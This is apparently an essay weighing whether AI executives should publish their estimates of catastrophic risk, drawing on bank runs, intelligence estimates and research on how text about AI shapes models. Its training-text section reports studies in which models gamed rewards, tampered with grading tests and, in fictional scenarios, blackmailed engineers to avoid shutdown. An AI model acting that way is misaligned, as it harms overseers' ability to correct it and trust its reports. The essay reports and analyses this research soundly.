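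The researchers varied only the maximum chance of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. They had expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants were much more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. Being behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but that result was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so both need retesting.

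A setback in this game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, including the player's rival. Officials also have advisers and more at stake than a participant's fee. Still, if raising the danger from 60% to 90% barely changes how competitors behave, an executive's estimate probably won't start or stop a race among people who are watching one another's moves.

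### Saturation and the chief executive's word

Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios, and millions of people learned from the argument about it that AI researchers estimate the chance of human extinction. This publicity weakens the argument that further warnings would draw attention to dangerous AI. For example, if 100 groups in the world might respond to a warning by seeking dangerous AI, and 95 of them have already heard one, another executive's estimate can alert at most the other five.

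The history of that post also shows a weakness in this reply. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, saying that "the world is in peril", his post drew about one million in two days. Anyone who had argued in August 2026 that the public had already heard this warning and would not notice another would have been badly wrong.

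Lichtenberg mentioned a possible explanation from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, the availability cascade, in which a belief can seem more plausible simply because people keep repeating it. A cascade can amplify a true claim as easily as a false one. If one is under way, another estimate might add to it even among people who have already heard dozens.

But views are a poor measure of an attention hazard. One person can account for several, and most of the people who saw Coxon's post could not build advanced AI or a biological weapon if they wanted to. The governments, investors and rival laboratories that could join a race had access to such estimates long before. Katja Grace's chronology, *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, describes her 2016 survey of AI experts, whose median answer gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The survey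 paper was, by one measure, the sixteenth most discussed paper of 2017. The saturation reply is therefore strong for these potential competitors. It is less certain for terrorists, because nobody knows exactly what they have read, though a risk estimate still doesn't give them a method of attack.

Chief executives might be an exception, because people assume they know things others don't. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, told Axios it was "telling" that Anthropic's own founder had put a number on the odds that his creation could endanger humanity. Hubinger was also speaking from inside the company, though not as a chief executive, and Axios wrote that his public support made Coxon's warning far more explosive.

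Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) includes a Financial Times analysis, which estimated that about five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and critics said the company was partly to blame.

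If the critics are right, a chief executive's statements can influence a government. But Anthropic had also described in detail how well one of its models could break into computers, and officials hardly needed an estimate of the probability of catastrophe to find that alarming. They responded by restricting access, which is the opposite of what people who fear that warnings spread the technology would expect. The ban might have encouraged other countries to build their own models, but they would have been reacting more to losing access than to anything Amodei said.

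A speaker's rank also explains less of the attention a warning gets than one might expect. Amodei gave his 25% estimate in September 2025, yet a year later millions of people were still surprised to learn, because of a researcher few of them had heard of, that anybody made such estimates. Lichtenberg thought timing was the main difference. Americans had turned against data centres during 2026, and a recent poll had found that 64% did not think it good to build them rapidly. A chief executive's estimate may get more attention than a stranger's on the same day, but neither she nor anyone advising her to keep quiet can tell in advance how much more.

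A public figure would probably attract the most attention by reversing her position. If Altman, who has called the odds "very low", announced that they were 30%, the figure would be front-page news even if people had already seen many other estimates. Many people would want to know what had changed his mind, which again raises the risk of leaking hazardous detail. Avoiding this attention would also be an odd reason for him never to have given an estimate, since a higher figure would surprise people less if they had watched it rise.

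Refusing to speak can also attract attention. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices one may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The reporter on Capitol Hill who asked Altman for a number had already drawn listeners' attention to the catastrophe, whatever Altman answered.

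## Harm that works through belief: self-fulfilling forecasts and fear

In banking, a bare estimate can do great damage without giving anyone a method, revealing a technical secret or attracting an attacker. Suppose a regulator announces, without saying why, that a solvent bank has a one in three chance of failing this year. Her statement may ruin the bank, because a bank's survival depends partly on whether its customers expect it to survive.

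### How a judgment can break a bank

Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors $1,000 each. It keeps $10,000 in cash and has lent out the other $90,000. Borrowers will repay $100,000 in a year, but if the bank has to sell the loans today, buyers will pay only 60 cents for each dollar lent.

If 21 or fewer depositors withdraw, the bank can pay them and still give everyone else their $1,000 next year. If 22 withdraw, it has to sell so many loans that it can't pay the rest in full. If all 100 come at once, the bank can raise only $64,000, so the first 64 get their money and the last 36 get nothing.

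A depositor who expects the others to leave their money in the bank should therefore do the same, and one who expects them to run should try to withdraw first. Either expectation comes true if enough depositors share it, a mechanism the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out in 1983. The regulator's announcement can move everybody from the first expectation to the second. Even a depositor who thinks the regulator is wrong should withdraw if he thinks the others believe her.

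Deposit insurance can prevent a run, since an insured depositor gains nothing by being first. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) described a study by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, of three banks that suffered runs in 2023. Insurance did not cover 94% of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, or nearly three-quarters of those at Signature Bank and First Republic. Silicon Valley Bank had also lost heavily on its bonds, so the run did not destroy a healthy bank. Still, the people who ran were mostly those the theory would predict. Fully insured retail depositors were far less likely to run, and the largest depositors were more likely to leave than other uninsured ones.

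American bank supervisors keep their ratings of banks secret. Under a system called CAMELS, examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Advisory on the Confidentiality of the Supervisory Rating* (2005) reminded banks that the law forbids them to disclose the rating, even to an insurer deciding whether to cover the bank's directors, and that offenders may face criminal penalties. The advisory does not explain the ban. Two common explanations are that disclosure could cause runs and that bankers may be franker with examiners if what they say is kept confidential.

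The advisory listed what an insurer could consult instead, including the bank's quarterly financial reports. So supervisors let the public see much of the data but withhold their judgment. The bird flu board originally wanted the judgment public and the data private. Both policies make sense, because a virologist's methods are dangerous in the hands of anyone who can follow them, while a bank rating is dangerous if enough people believe it.

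The FDIC also keeps a list of "problem banks". It doesn't publish their names, but it used to publish how many there were and their total assets. Richter (2025), in *FDIC Ends Disclosing Total Assets of Banks on “Problem Bank List”*, reported that the FDIC stopped publishing the assets in February 2025 because the figure might trigger a "disorderly run". Presumably, if a very large bank joined the list, the total would jump and people would guess which bank it was. The number of banks is still public, and S&P Global (2026) gave it as 47 for the second quarter of 2026. A depositor can't tell from that number whether his own bank is in trouble, so it gives him little reason to withdraw his money.

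An estimate with no technical detail can therefore still be hazardous if the outcome depends on what people believe and believing the estimate gives them a reason to do something harmful. An executive who wants to keep her estimate of AI catastrophe private could reasonably ask whether her case is like the regulator's.

### Feedback from a forecast

Let s be the estimate that a speaker announces, and suppose that the public believes it. The simplest way to describe its effect on the chance of catastrophe, P, is

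P = a + b × s

Here a is the chance if the public believed there was no danger, and b measures how strongly belief affects the outcome. A positive b makes the forecast self-fulfilling, and a negative b makes it self-defeating.

If a is 10% and b is 0.2, P rises from 11% to 15% when the public's estimate rises from 5% to 25%. If b is −0.2, the same rise in the estimate lowers P from 9% to 5%. If the catastrophe is extinction, a 4-percentage-point change in P represents 320 million expected deaths, so the sign of b matters a great deal.

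An honest forecaster also has to account for how her forecast changes the chance she is estimating. If a is 10% and b is 0.2, announcing 10% raises the chance to 12%. She would have to announce a/(1 − b), or 12.5%, for her forecast to remain correct once everybody believes it. If b is −0.2, that figure is about 8.3%. Feedback of this size barely changes the figure she should give, though it could be a strong reason for or against giving one at all.

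A straight line is a crude description, because in the bank example the first 21 withdrawals do no lasting harm and the twenty-second is ruinous. A single b also combines the reactions of very different listeners. A bank is more likely to fail when depositors hear that it has a bad rating, but it may be less likely to fail when supervisors know. Bloomberg Law's *US Regulators Propose Reshaping Secret Bank Ratings Process* (2026) explains that the rating helps determine how closely supervisors watch the bank and how much capital it must hold. Keeping ratings confidential lets supervisors take these precautions without starting a run.

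Nobody has measured b for AI catastrophe, so working out its sign requires asking how each group of listeners would respond and whether their response would make the catastrophe more likely.

### Fatalism, backlash and restraint

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei mentioned one way b could be positive. He called the conviction that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". People who think nothing can help are unlikely to try, and if enough of them are researchers or legislators, the danger grows.

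This is a good argument against telling people that catastrophe is certain, but a 25% chance is far from certain. Fatalism also depends less on the size of a risk than on whether anyone can reduce it. A year's work that cut a 60% risk to 50% would do a hundred times as much good as work that cut a 2% risk to 1.9%. Explaining what would lower the risk can discourage fatalism, which is a reason to include that explanation with a frightening estimate.

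Amodei also worried about backlash. In his view, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent during the alarm of 2023–24, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought this was bound to provoke a reaction that would polarize the issue and cause gridlock. By 2025–26, he wrote, the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions, even though the danger was considerably closer.

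If he is right, an alarming statement can raise the risk by discrediting precaution. But he was giving his impression, and American politics changed for many other reasons in those years. He also blamed how people had expressed their warnings, and then gave many of his own at length, so he evidently did not think silence was safer.

The closest analogue of a bank run would be a collapse of restraint among AI developers. Bostrom used the term "norm hazard" for the risk that true information will disrupt the expectations that a useful norm depends on. An honest person may prosper in a society with little corruption but would lose out where everyone else cheats, so news that corruption is common can make it more common. Similarly, several AI companies might each hold back from a dangerous experiment only as long as they expect the others to.

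But restraint would collapse because of what the companies believed about one another. For a depositor, expecting the bank to fail is almost the same as expecting other people to withdraw. A developer, however, can think that AI is extremely dangerous and still expect its rivals to be careful. Hearing that a rival's chief executive is frightened might even strengthen that expectation. The claim "We can't stop, because they won't" is much more likely to end restraint than a 25% estimate of catastrophic risk. The race experiment described earlier fits this, since participants reacted to an opponent's unsafe choices but hardly at all to whether the maximum danger was 60% or 90%.

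### Precaution

The main reason to expect a negative b is that people who take a danger seriously often take precautions, as the would-be makers of mirror life did. With AI, these might include testing requirements, stricter security or slower development. Most of these cost money, and governments are unlikely to impose them unless voters and legislators think the risk is worth paying to reduce.

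Precautions can also go wrong. Amodei warned that regulations commonly backfire or worsen the problem they are meant to solve, especially when a technology is changing quickly. He favoured limited rules for now, and stronger ones if evidence of imminent, concrete danger grew. A poorly designed law passed in alarm could turn a negative b into a positive one. But if legislators are not alarmed, they may not pass good laws either.

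The public has no equivalent of a withdrawal. Nobody can escape an AI catastrophe by leaving before their neighbours do, so public worry alone seems unlikely to cause one. For the public, b is probably negative, though perhaps close to zero because many people will worry and do nothing. For governments and companies already competing to build the technology, b could be positive or negative.

Not knowing whether b is positive or negative is not in itself a reason to stay silent. If an executive thinks b is equally likely to be 0.2 or −0.2, then raising the public's estimate by 20 points is as likely to add 4 points of risk as to remove 4, so the expected change is zero.

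### Warnings as training text

A forecast might also fulfil itself through the AI models trained on it. Developers train language models on internet text, including many descriptions of machines that deceive people or turn on them. A model might learn from this text that AIs usually behave this way, and then do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means a tendency to act against the intentions of the people who built or use a system.

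Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training several models from scratch, varying only the material about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a dangerous choice. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

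The researchers then gave the models thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make it follow the developers' specification, or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values while fooling the evaluators. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in only some of the questions. The table shows the share of misaligned answers before any further training.

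| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that what people write about AI can affect a model's answers. But the reduction of 14 to 18 points came from a filter that flagged more than 9% of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI and stories about evil machines. The difference is the combined effect of nearly everything the data contained about AI, and executives' estimates were a tiny part of that.

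Adding documents about misaligned AI had much less effect than adding documents about well-behaved AI, and no effect on questions the documents did not cover. After post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to act as an assistant, the model trained on the extra misalignment documents gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggested that early exposure to bad behaviour might make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

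They acknowledged that choosing between two written answers is a poor substitute for real behavior, and they lacked the resources to train each model several times to see how much the results varied by chance. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test closer to commercial practice. OpenAI's researchers compared three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. They trained one version on documents about good AIs and another on documents about bad ones, using about 340 million tokens from the same collection as before, and skipped this step for the third. They then gave all three extensive training in reasoning but no safety training, which might have hidden a difference.

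On questions like those Tice and colleagues had used, the three versions differed in the expected order, but by less. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the version trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On tasks the models had to carry out, average scores did not differ significantly. On one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. OpenAI had no firm explanation, but thought the documents might make the idea of misbehaviour more salient, so that the model learned more easily to avoid it.

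In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, description alone did lead to worse behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that claimed, without giving demonstrations, that Claude often games its reward, meaning that it earns a high score by violating the intent of a request. In the largest model, reward gaming rose from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses, while documents claiming that Claude never does this reduced it to 3.5%. One of the other models showed no increase.

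Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst effects, such as tampering with the tests that grade a program. In a supplementary experiment, however, models trained on the bad documents seemed normal after one kind of post-training, but became more preoccupied with reward than other models when the researchers later put them in an environment that encouraged cheating. The documents may therefore still have influenced the models after the effects on behaviour had disappeared.

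Anthropic believes something similar happened in its own products. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary chats, had not prepared the models to use software tools on their own. In an unfamiliar situation, a model fell back on what it had learned about AIs before that training, most likely from science fiction. Gulf News (*Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

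Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave. They also found that a model misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was drawing on a general picture of AIs. These results are good evidence that this picture affects behavior and that better stories can improve it, but weaker evidence about where it came from, since nobody retrained Claude without the science fiction.

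The influence of such text also seems fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught a model of about 110 billion parameters to choose ships for trading runs. They first trained it on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who followed a charter of rules even when this cost more, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%, although the model endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before.

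A small amount of training on what to do outweighed a huge amount of text about what dispatchers are like. This should reassure people who worry about how gloomy writing affects AI systems, though it is less reassuring for developers who hope uplifting writing will keep those systems safe.

### What one executive adds to the training text

Suppose 10,000 web pages report an executive's estimate, using 50 tokens each, for a total of 500,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens to raise misaligned answers by 6 points. If the effect is proportional to the amount of text, the reports of her estimate would add about 0.0005 points. Hu and colleagues saw most of their effect after about 59 million tokens, which would imply an increase nearer 0.04 points, though post-training then removed much of the effect.

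Both figures are rough, and a leading company's models are trained on far more text than these were, which may dilute the remark further. Tice and colleagues left open whether a fixed quantity of text has the same influence on a larger model. But the documents in both experiments also described how an AI behaves, whereas "There is a 25% chance this goes very badly" doesn't describe any behaviour that a model could imitate. People might also cause the catastrophe themselves by misusing an obedient machine.

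Very little text is sometimes enough to change what chatbots say. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how academics invented an eye condition in 2024 and posted two obviously bogus papers about it on a preprint server. Chatbots later told users seeking medical information that the condition was real. But presumably nothing else had been written about the condition to compete with the two papers, and the chatbots had picked up a supposed fact rather than a disposition. If the example applies to AI risk, it applies best to the first detailed account of a new way for an AI to misbehave. It applies less well to another estimate of the odds of catastrophe, since by 2026 there was already a vast literature of that kind.

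*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post prompted by Hu and colleagues' experiment, reached a similar conclusion. It recommended keeping most discussion of AI threats public and withholding an idea only if it was new, hard to think of or especially horrific. The advice was about threat models, meaning accounts of how an AI might cause harm, and gives no reason to hide a probability.

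A developer also has a much simpler remedy than keeping its chief executive silent. It can delete the executive's interviews from its own training data or add documents about AIs that behave well, and other developers can do the same. Tice and colleagues found that adding such documents worked far better than deletion. The executive's silence would also leave the novels in the training data.

### Fear

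An estimate could also do harm without affecting the chance of catastrophe, by making people miserable. Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, discussed this by recounting a prank from his first year at university. He and some friends told a computer lab full of students writing term papers that a virus was spreading through the machines. People screamed, pulled out cables and switched off computers, and some lost work in the week before finals. When the pranksters confessed, some students did not believe them.

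Cantrill, who builds computers for a living, told the story days after Coxon and Hubinger had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He said this would give a newborn a greater than one in ten chance of dying because of AI before starting middle school. He said he had never seen technologists spread fear so irresponsibly, and he complained that the number of frightened experts had become a kind of evidence.

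Bostrom's account of information cascades supports that last complaint. He imagined a line of drivers on their way to a music festival, reaching a junction with vandalized signs. Each has a two in three chance of remembering the way. If the first two both turn right, the third follows them even if he remembers that the festival is to the left, and so does everyone behind him. The first two have a one in nine chance of both being wrong, in which case everyone gets lost. The drivers can see one another's choices but not the reasons for them. In the same way, a hundred experts who give similar estimates may mostly be following the first few.

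But there was no virus in the computer lab. If there had been one, ejecting the disks might have saved people's work, and a student who knew about it would have been wrong to keep quiet to avoid a scene. Cantrill thinks the 10% estimate is similarly unfounded. He argues that intelligence alone accomplishes little in the physical world, where digital systems have only the power people give them, and he wants evidence strong enough to support such an extraordinary claim.

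Cantrill is therefore objecting to false or unsupported information, which falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard. If he became convinced that the chance really was 10%, nothing in his essay would give him a reason to hide it. He says that experts hold the public's trust and must not abuse it, and hiding a danger they believed in would abuse that trust.

His story shows that correction, the usual remedy for misinformation, can fail even when it comes within minutes. Someone with little confidence in a frightening number should think carefully before announcing it. The panic was probably unusual, though, because the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who studied disasters for decades, found that people seldom panic in them.

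In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling" and is angrier about the distress they cause. He imagines Ford publishing a slick report saying that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, they should stop building the technology at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

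Neither half of this argument supports keeping a sincere estimate secret. On Newport's view, a company that believes its warnings is at fault for continuing to build, and saying less about the danger would not correct that. Ford's customers would want it to fix the trucks, but if it refused, they would still want to know about the fires. A company that doesn't believe its warnings is being dishonest, and should stop giving them because what it says is untrue.

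Newport wants AI companies to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products, explaining the benefits of their tools, justifying the costs and affirming that they do not intend to cause existential damage. An executive who privately thought the chance of catastrophe was 25% could truthfully say all of this and still badly mislead her customers. In a related reply, one of Newport's readers recalled that fossil fuel companies knew of grave risks in the 1970s and worked hard to conceal them.

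He also claims that the warnings damage the mental health of tens of millions of people, but he cites no study. Another reader, who was just entering adulthood, wrote about longing for stability and being sick of promises of a technological singularity. Such distress is real and deserves some weight, but there is no measure of how common it is, or of how much comes from estimates of catastrophe rather than talk of mass unemployment, which Newport also counts as doom trolling.

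A generous guess shows roughly how much distress would matter. Suppose an estimate makes 50 million people miserable for a day, and that a miserable day is a tenth as bad as losing a day of life. The harm equals about 13,700 lost years of life. If the estimate also leads to precautions that lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, or 320,000 years if each person has 40 years left. The distress would outweigh the benefit only if the estimate lowered the chance of extinction by less than about one in 23 million. However, the distress is more certain than the benefit, and if b is positive, it adds to a result that is already bad.

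The dying mother in Bostrom's example could do nothing to bring back her son, whereas people who hear of a possible catastrophe may be able to help prevent it. Bostrom still noted some reasons to tell her of his death, since she might want to change her will and concealing such news might erode trust. On some moral theories, a life is also worse if a person spends it ignorant of what matters most to her, even if she feels content. People facing a possible catastrophe have all of these reasons to want the truth too.

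Speakers can reduce distress through their choice of words. Bostrom called the risk from vivid wording an evocation hazard, since a dry description of the same event may leave the reader calm. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10% within the next decade" is fairly dry. Cantrill's sentence about the newborn baby is probably the most upsetting version of that estimate, though he wrote it to reassure people.

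### Harm to the speaker

An executive may worry less about distressing the public than about how her estimate would affect her own or her company's reputation. This is the embarrassment hazard mentioned earlier, which Bostrom thought could cost a firm billions of dollars. He also observed that the same information can endanger one person and protect another. When the police learn where a criminal is hiding, the criminal faces an information hazard, but everyone else may be safer.

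Likewise, a company may suffer when people learn that its chief executive thinks the technology could kill them. That harm can't justify keeping silent towards those people, because the company would be protecting itself by denying them the chance to protect themselves. Bostrom believed that the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan lasted longer because American and Soviet leaders wanted to avoid the humiliation of admitting defeat, and the delay harmed soldiers and civilians.

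Embarrassment can harm the public indirectly. Bostrom cited a study of the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. After the committee began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings, members apparently voiced less dissent and the quality of debate seemed to fall. An AI company could likewise reasonably keep private the estimates that employees give in internal meetings, since employees might otherwise understate their fears to one another. But the chief executive could still announce her own estimate after the meeting.

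Secret bank ratings also protect reputations, but supervisors impose the secrecy, and it covers good ratings as well as bad ones. A bank with a 1, the best rating, cannot advertise it. By contrast, an AI executive who calls the risk "very low" when she is confident but declines to comment when she is worried is choosing to disclose only her favorable judgments.

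## Publishing a judgment while keeping its evidence confidential

One could argue that an executive should never say there is a 25% chance of catastrophe, even if the estimate itself is harmless, because it leads to questions she can answer fully only by disclosing enabling detail. She can expect somebody to ask how the catastrophe would happen, and if she answers vaguely, she will sound as though she made the number up. To give a full answer, she may have to describe a test in which a model helped with a pathogen, and the interviewer will then want to know which pathogen and which step.

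This is probably the best indirect argument for silence. It assumes only that people will ask for evidence and that some of the evidence is dangerous, and both are often true.

### The demand for evidence

In September 2026, Cantrill and Greg Notch both complained that the people giving warnings had not backed them up. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, described a milder disagreement. Coxon had told Wired that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach helped spur him to speak out. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, said that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents", which better security practices might address. But he would not predict the future, and he admitted that alignment looked much harder to work on than his own field.

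In July, Anthropic described three break-ins by its models more as operational failures than alignment failures, but after finding a fourth, it paid more attention to the models' own recklessness. An outsider could not have worked out from these events why Hubinger's figure was above 10% rather than 0.1%.

Someone under this sort of pressure may keep adding detail to satisfy the critics, as in Zhou and Freeman's follow-up to Amodei's forecast about the internet. But those critics were questioning a specific forecast, whereas people took Hubinger's estimate seriously without any account of how AI would kill everyone.

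The harm would come from the speaker's answer, which she controls. She can decline to describe the tests, as Amodei declined to explain how to make biological weapons. She might let something slip in a live interview, but she can reduce that risk by publishing her estimate and reasons in writing after a colleague has checked the reasons for hazardous detail.

If follow-up questions justify keeping a 25% risk estimate private, they also justify keeping a reassuring one private. When an executive calls the risk "very low", somebody can ask how she knows. A full answer would describe the company's safeguards, how it tested them and which attacks sometimes get through, all of which would help someone trying to defeat those safeguards.

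### How much of the reasoning is hazardous

The indirect argument is stronger if an estimate rests mostly on dangerous facts. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists four areas of risk as candidates for mandatory testing: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A full account of the first two would contain methods of attack. The other two depend much more on reasons that anyone can discuss without helping an attacker, such as the lack of a proven way to make a superintelligence pursue the goals people intend, or the pressure on each company to move quickly because its rivals will.

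Suppose an executive estimates a 25% risk of AI catastrophe, made up of 3 percentage points for engineered pathogens, 2 for cyberattacks, 12 for a superintelligence that nobody can control, and 8 for a war or dictatorship resulting from the race to build AI. For simplicity, assume that no two of these can happen together. She can explain 20 of the 25 points without describing a weapon or an intrusion. A sceptic who accepts her public reasons but disregards anything she won't explain should still arrive at 20%.

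If 20 of her 25 points came from pathogens, she would find it harder to justify her estimate publicly. She could still mention public facts, such as the DNA suppliers who filled an order for a dangerous sequence, but a listener might reasonably doubt that these add up to 20%. AI leaders haven't published such breakdowns, so nobody outside knows which case is more typical. But Christiano warned about building superintelligence without better alignment, and Hubinger warned about technology that might soon improve itself. Both are mostly risks that people can discuss openly.

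A researcher may sometimes have details to withhold, such as a particular way for a model to hide its behaviour from its monitors, or an insight that would help others build more powerful systems. MIRI was worried about the second kind. The researcher can leave these details out and still explain why she thinks monitoring is unreliable.

Critics often want to know exactly how an AI would kill everyone, which is the most hazardous part of the story. Yudkowsky has long answered that a chess novice can be sure a grandmaster will beat him without knowing which moves she will play. Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, made a similar point about large groups of coordinated AI agents, telling Hall that a motivated and clever enough collective "will figure out a way". If the prediction doesn't depend on any particular method, the speaker can withhold methods without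 weakening it much.

An obvious weakness of the comparison is that people have watched grandmasters beat novices many times, but nobody has played against a superintelligence. A detailed scenario would not fix this. It would show that one way of killing everyone is possible, but people who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 10% disagree mostly about whether such systems will arrive soon, whether they will turn against people, and whether anyone will stop them. The most dangerous detail is therefore often rather weak evidence for the estimate.

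### The Iraq white paper

Intelligence agencies regularly have to tell the public their conclusions without revealing how they got their information. In the United States, their most authoritative joint assessments are National Intelligence Estimates. Each opens with key judgments, which summarize the conclusions, followed by the evidence. Officials protect "sources and methods", such as an informant's identity or their ability to listen to a particular telephone, because an adversary who learned of them could arrest the informant or stop using the telephone.

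US intelligence agencies did this badly in October 2002. Three days after they finished a classified estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, the director of central intelligence published an unclassified white paper with nearly the same key judgments. Congress was then debating whether to authorize a war. The Senate Intelligence Committee later compared the two documents and found that the white paper left out many of the doubts in the classified estimate.

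| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | The agencies "judge" that all key parts of the programme are active | All key parts of the programme are active |
| Chemical stockpile | Little specific information, but probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | Probably a few hundred metric tons |
| Aluminium tubes | The Department of Energy thinks they are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some" specialists think they are probably for conventional weapons |
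| Drone aircraft | Probably for delivering biological weapons, but Air Force intelligence thinks the main role is reconnaissance | "Most analysts" think it is probably for delivering biological weapons |

The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* gives another example from the committee's findings. The agencies wrote in the classified version that they "assess" that Baghdad had resumed making mustard gas and nerve agents, but stated this as fact in the public version.

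None of this protected a source. The official who supervised the drafting told the committee that he had avoided "we" for reasons of style, because he didn't know which agency's name would go on the paper, so "we" might have referred to nobody. A 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once but still expressed doubt, with phrases like "probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests".

Officials had a hazard argument for concealing which agencies disagreed. If Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it would know that this was a believable cover story. The worry was sensible, but the white paper already mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, so Iraq could find the cover story there. The paper left out that the dissenters included the Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear experts,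 and that the four agencies that analysed every kind of intelligence were split two against two. Withholding those facts kept little from Iraq but prevented Americans from judging how seriously to take the doubt.

The committee concluded that omitting the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. It also found no evidence that administration officials had pressured analysts to change their views on Iraq's weapons. A company could unintentionally distort its own assessment in the same way. Its researchers might write that they think the risk is low, but that they disagree widely and have tested few of the relevant cases. The press office might then shorten this to "the risk is low".

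With a more accurate summary, people deciding whether to support the invasion would have known that the experts were less certain than they sounded. The agencies would still have been wrong. A presidential commission later called them "dead wrong" about almost everything they had said before the war about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Uncertainty and disagreement are usually safe to publish. If a company's safety researchers put the chance of catastrophe anywhere between 1% and 60%, with a median of 8%, an attacker learns no more from the range than from the median, and publishing the range keeps the public from mistaking one person's view for a consensus.

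### The 2007 estimate on Iran

The agencies changed their practice after Iraq. By 2007 each estimate included a box that explained terms such as "we judge" and distinguished how likely something was from how confident the analysts were. According to National Intelligence Council (2007), the heads of the main collecting agencies also had to formally assess the strengths and weaknesses of their sources, and the key judgments had to prominently display disagreements among agencies and explain them.

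The most visible test of these reforms was an estimate of Iran's nuclear intentions, which Congress had ordered in a defence law. In the passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the law called for an unclassified summary of the key judgments "consistent with the protection of intelligence sources and methods". An AI company would need nearly the same policy, but protecting enabling detail instead of sources and methods.

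*The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013), a case study published by the CIA, reports that the estimate ran to 140 pages and had 1,500 source notes. The government released only the key judgments, on 3 December 2007. In the first clause, the agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. Carnegie Endowment (2007) pointed out the contrast with 2005, when the agencies had judged with equally high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. They now said they did not know whether it intended to.

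Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, ordered in October that key judgments should stay classified. According to Mother Jones' *New Iran NIE Shocker*, one of his reasons was that he didn't want young analysts writing with a public debate in mind. The board that approved the estimate on 27 November also decided not to release it, but President George W. Bush overruled them within a week.

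McConnell's deputy, Donald Kerr, explained the decision in *Statement by the Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence* (Kerr, 2007). He wrote that officials weigh the information's importance to open discussion against the need to protect sources and methods. The agencies had made numerous public statements based on their 2005 assessment, and since their understanding had changed, he thought they should correct the record. Another reason, for Bush and his vice-president, Dick Cheney, was that they expected the judgments to leak and wanted to influence the news coverage.

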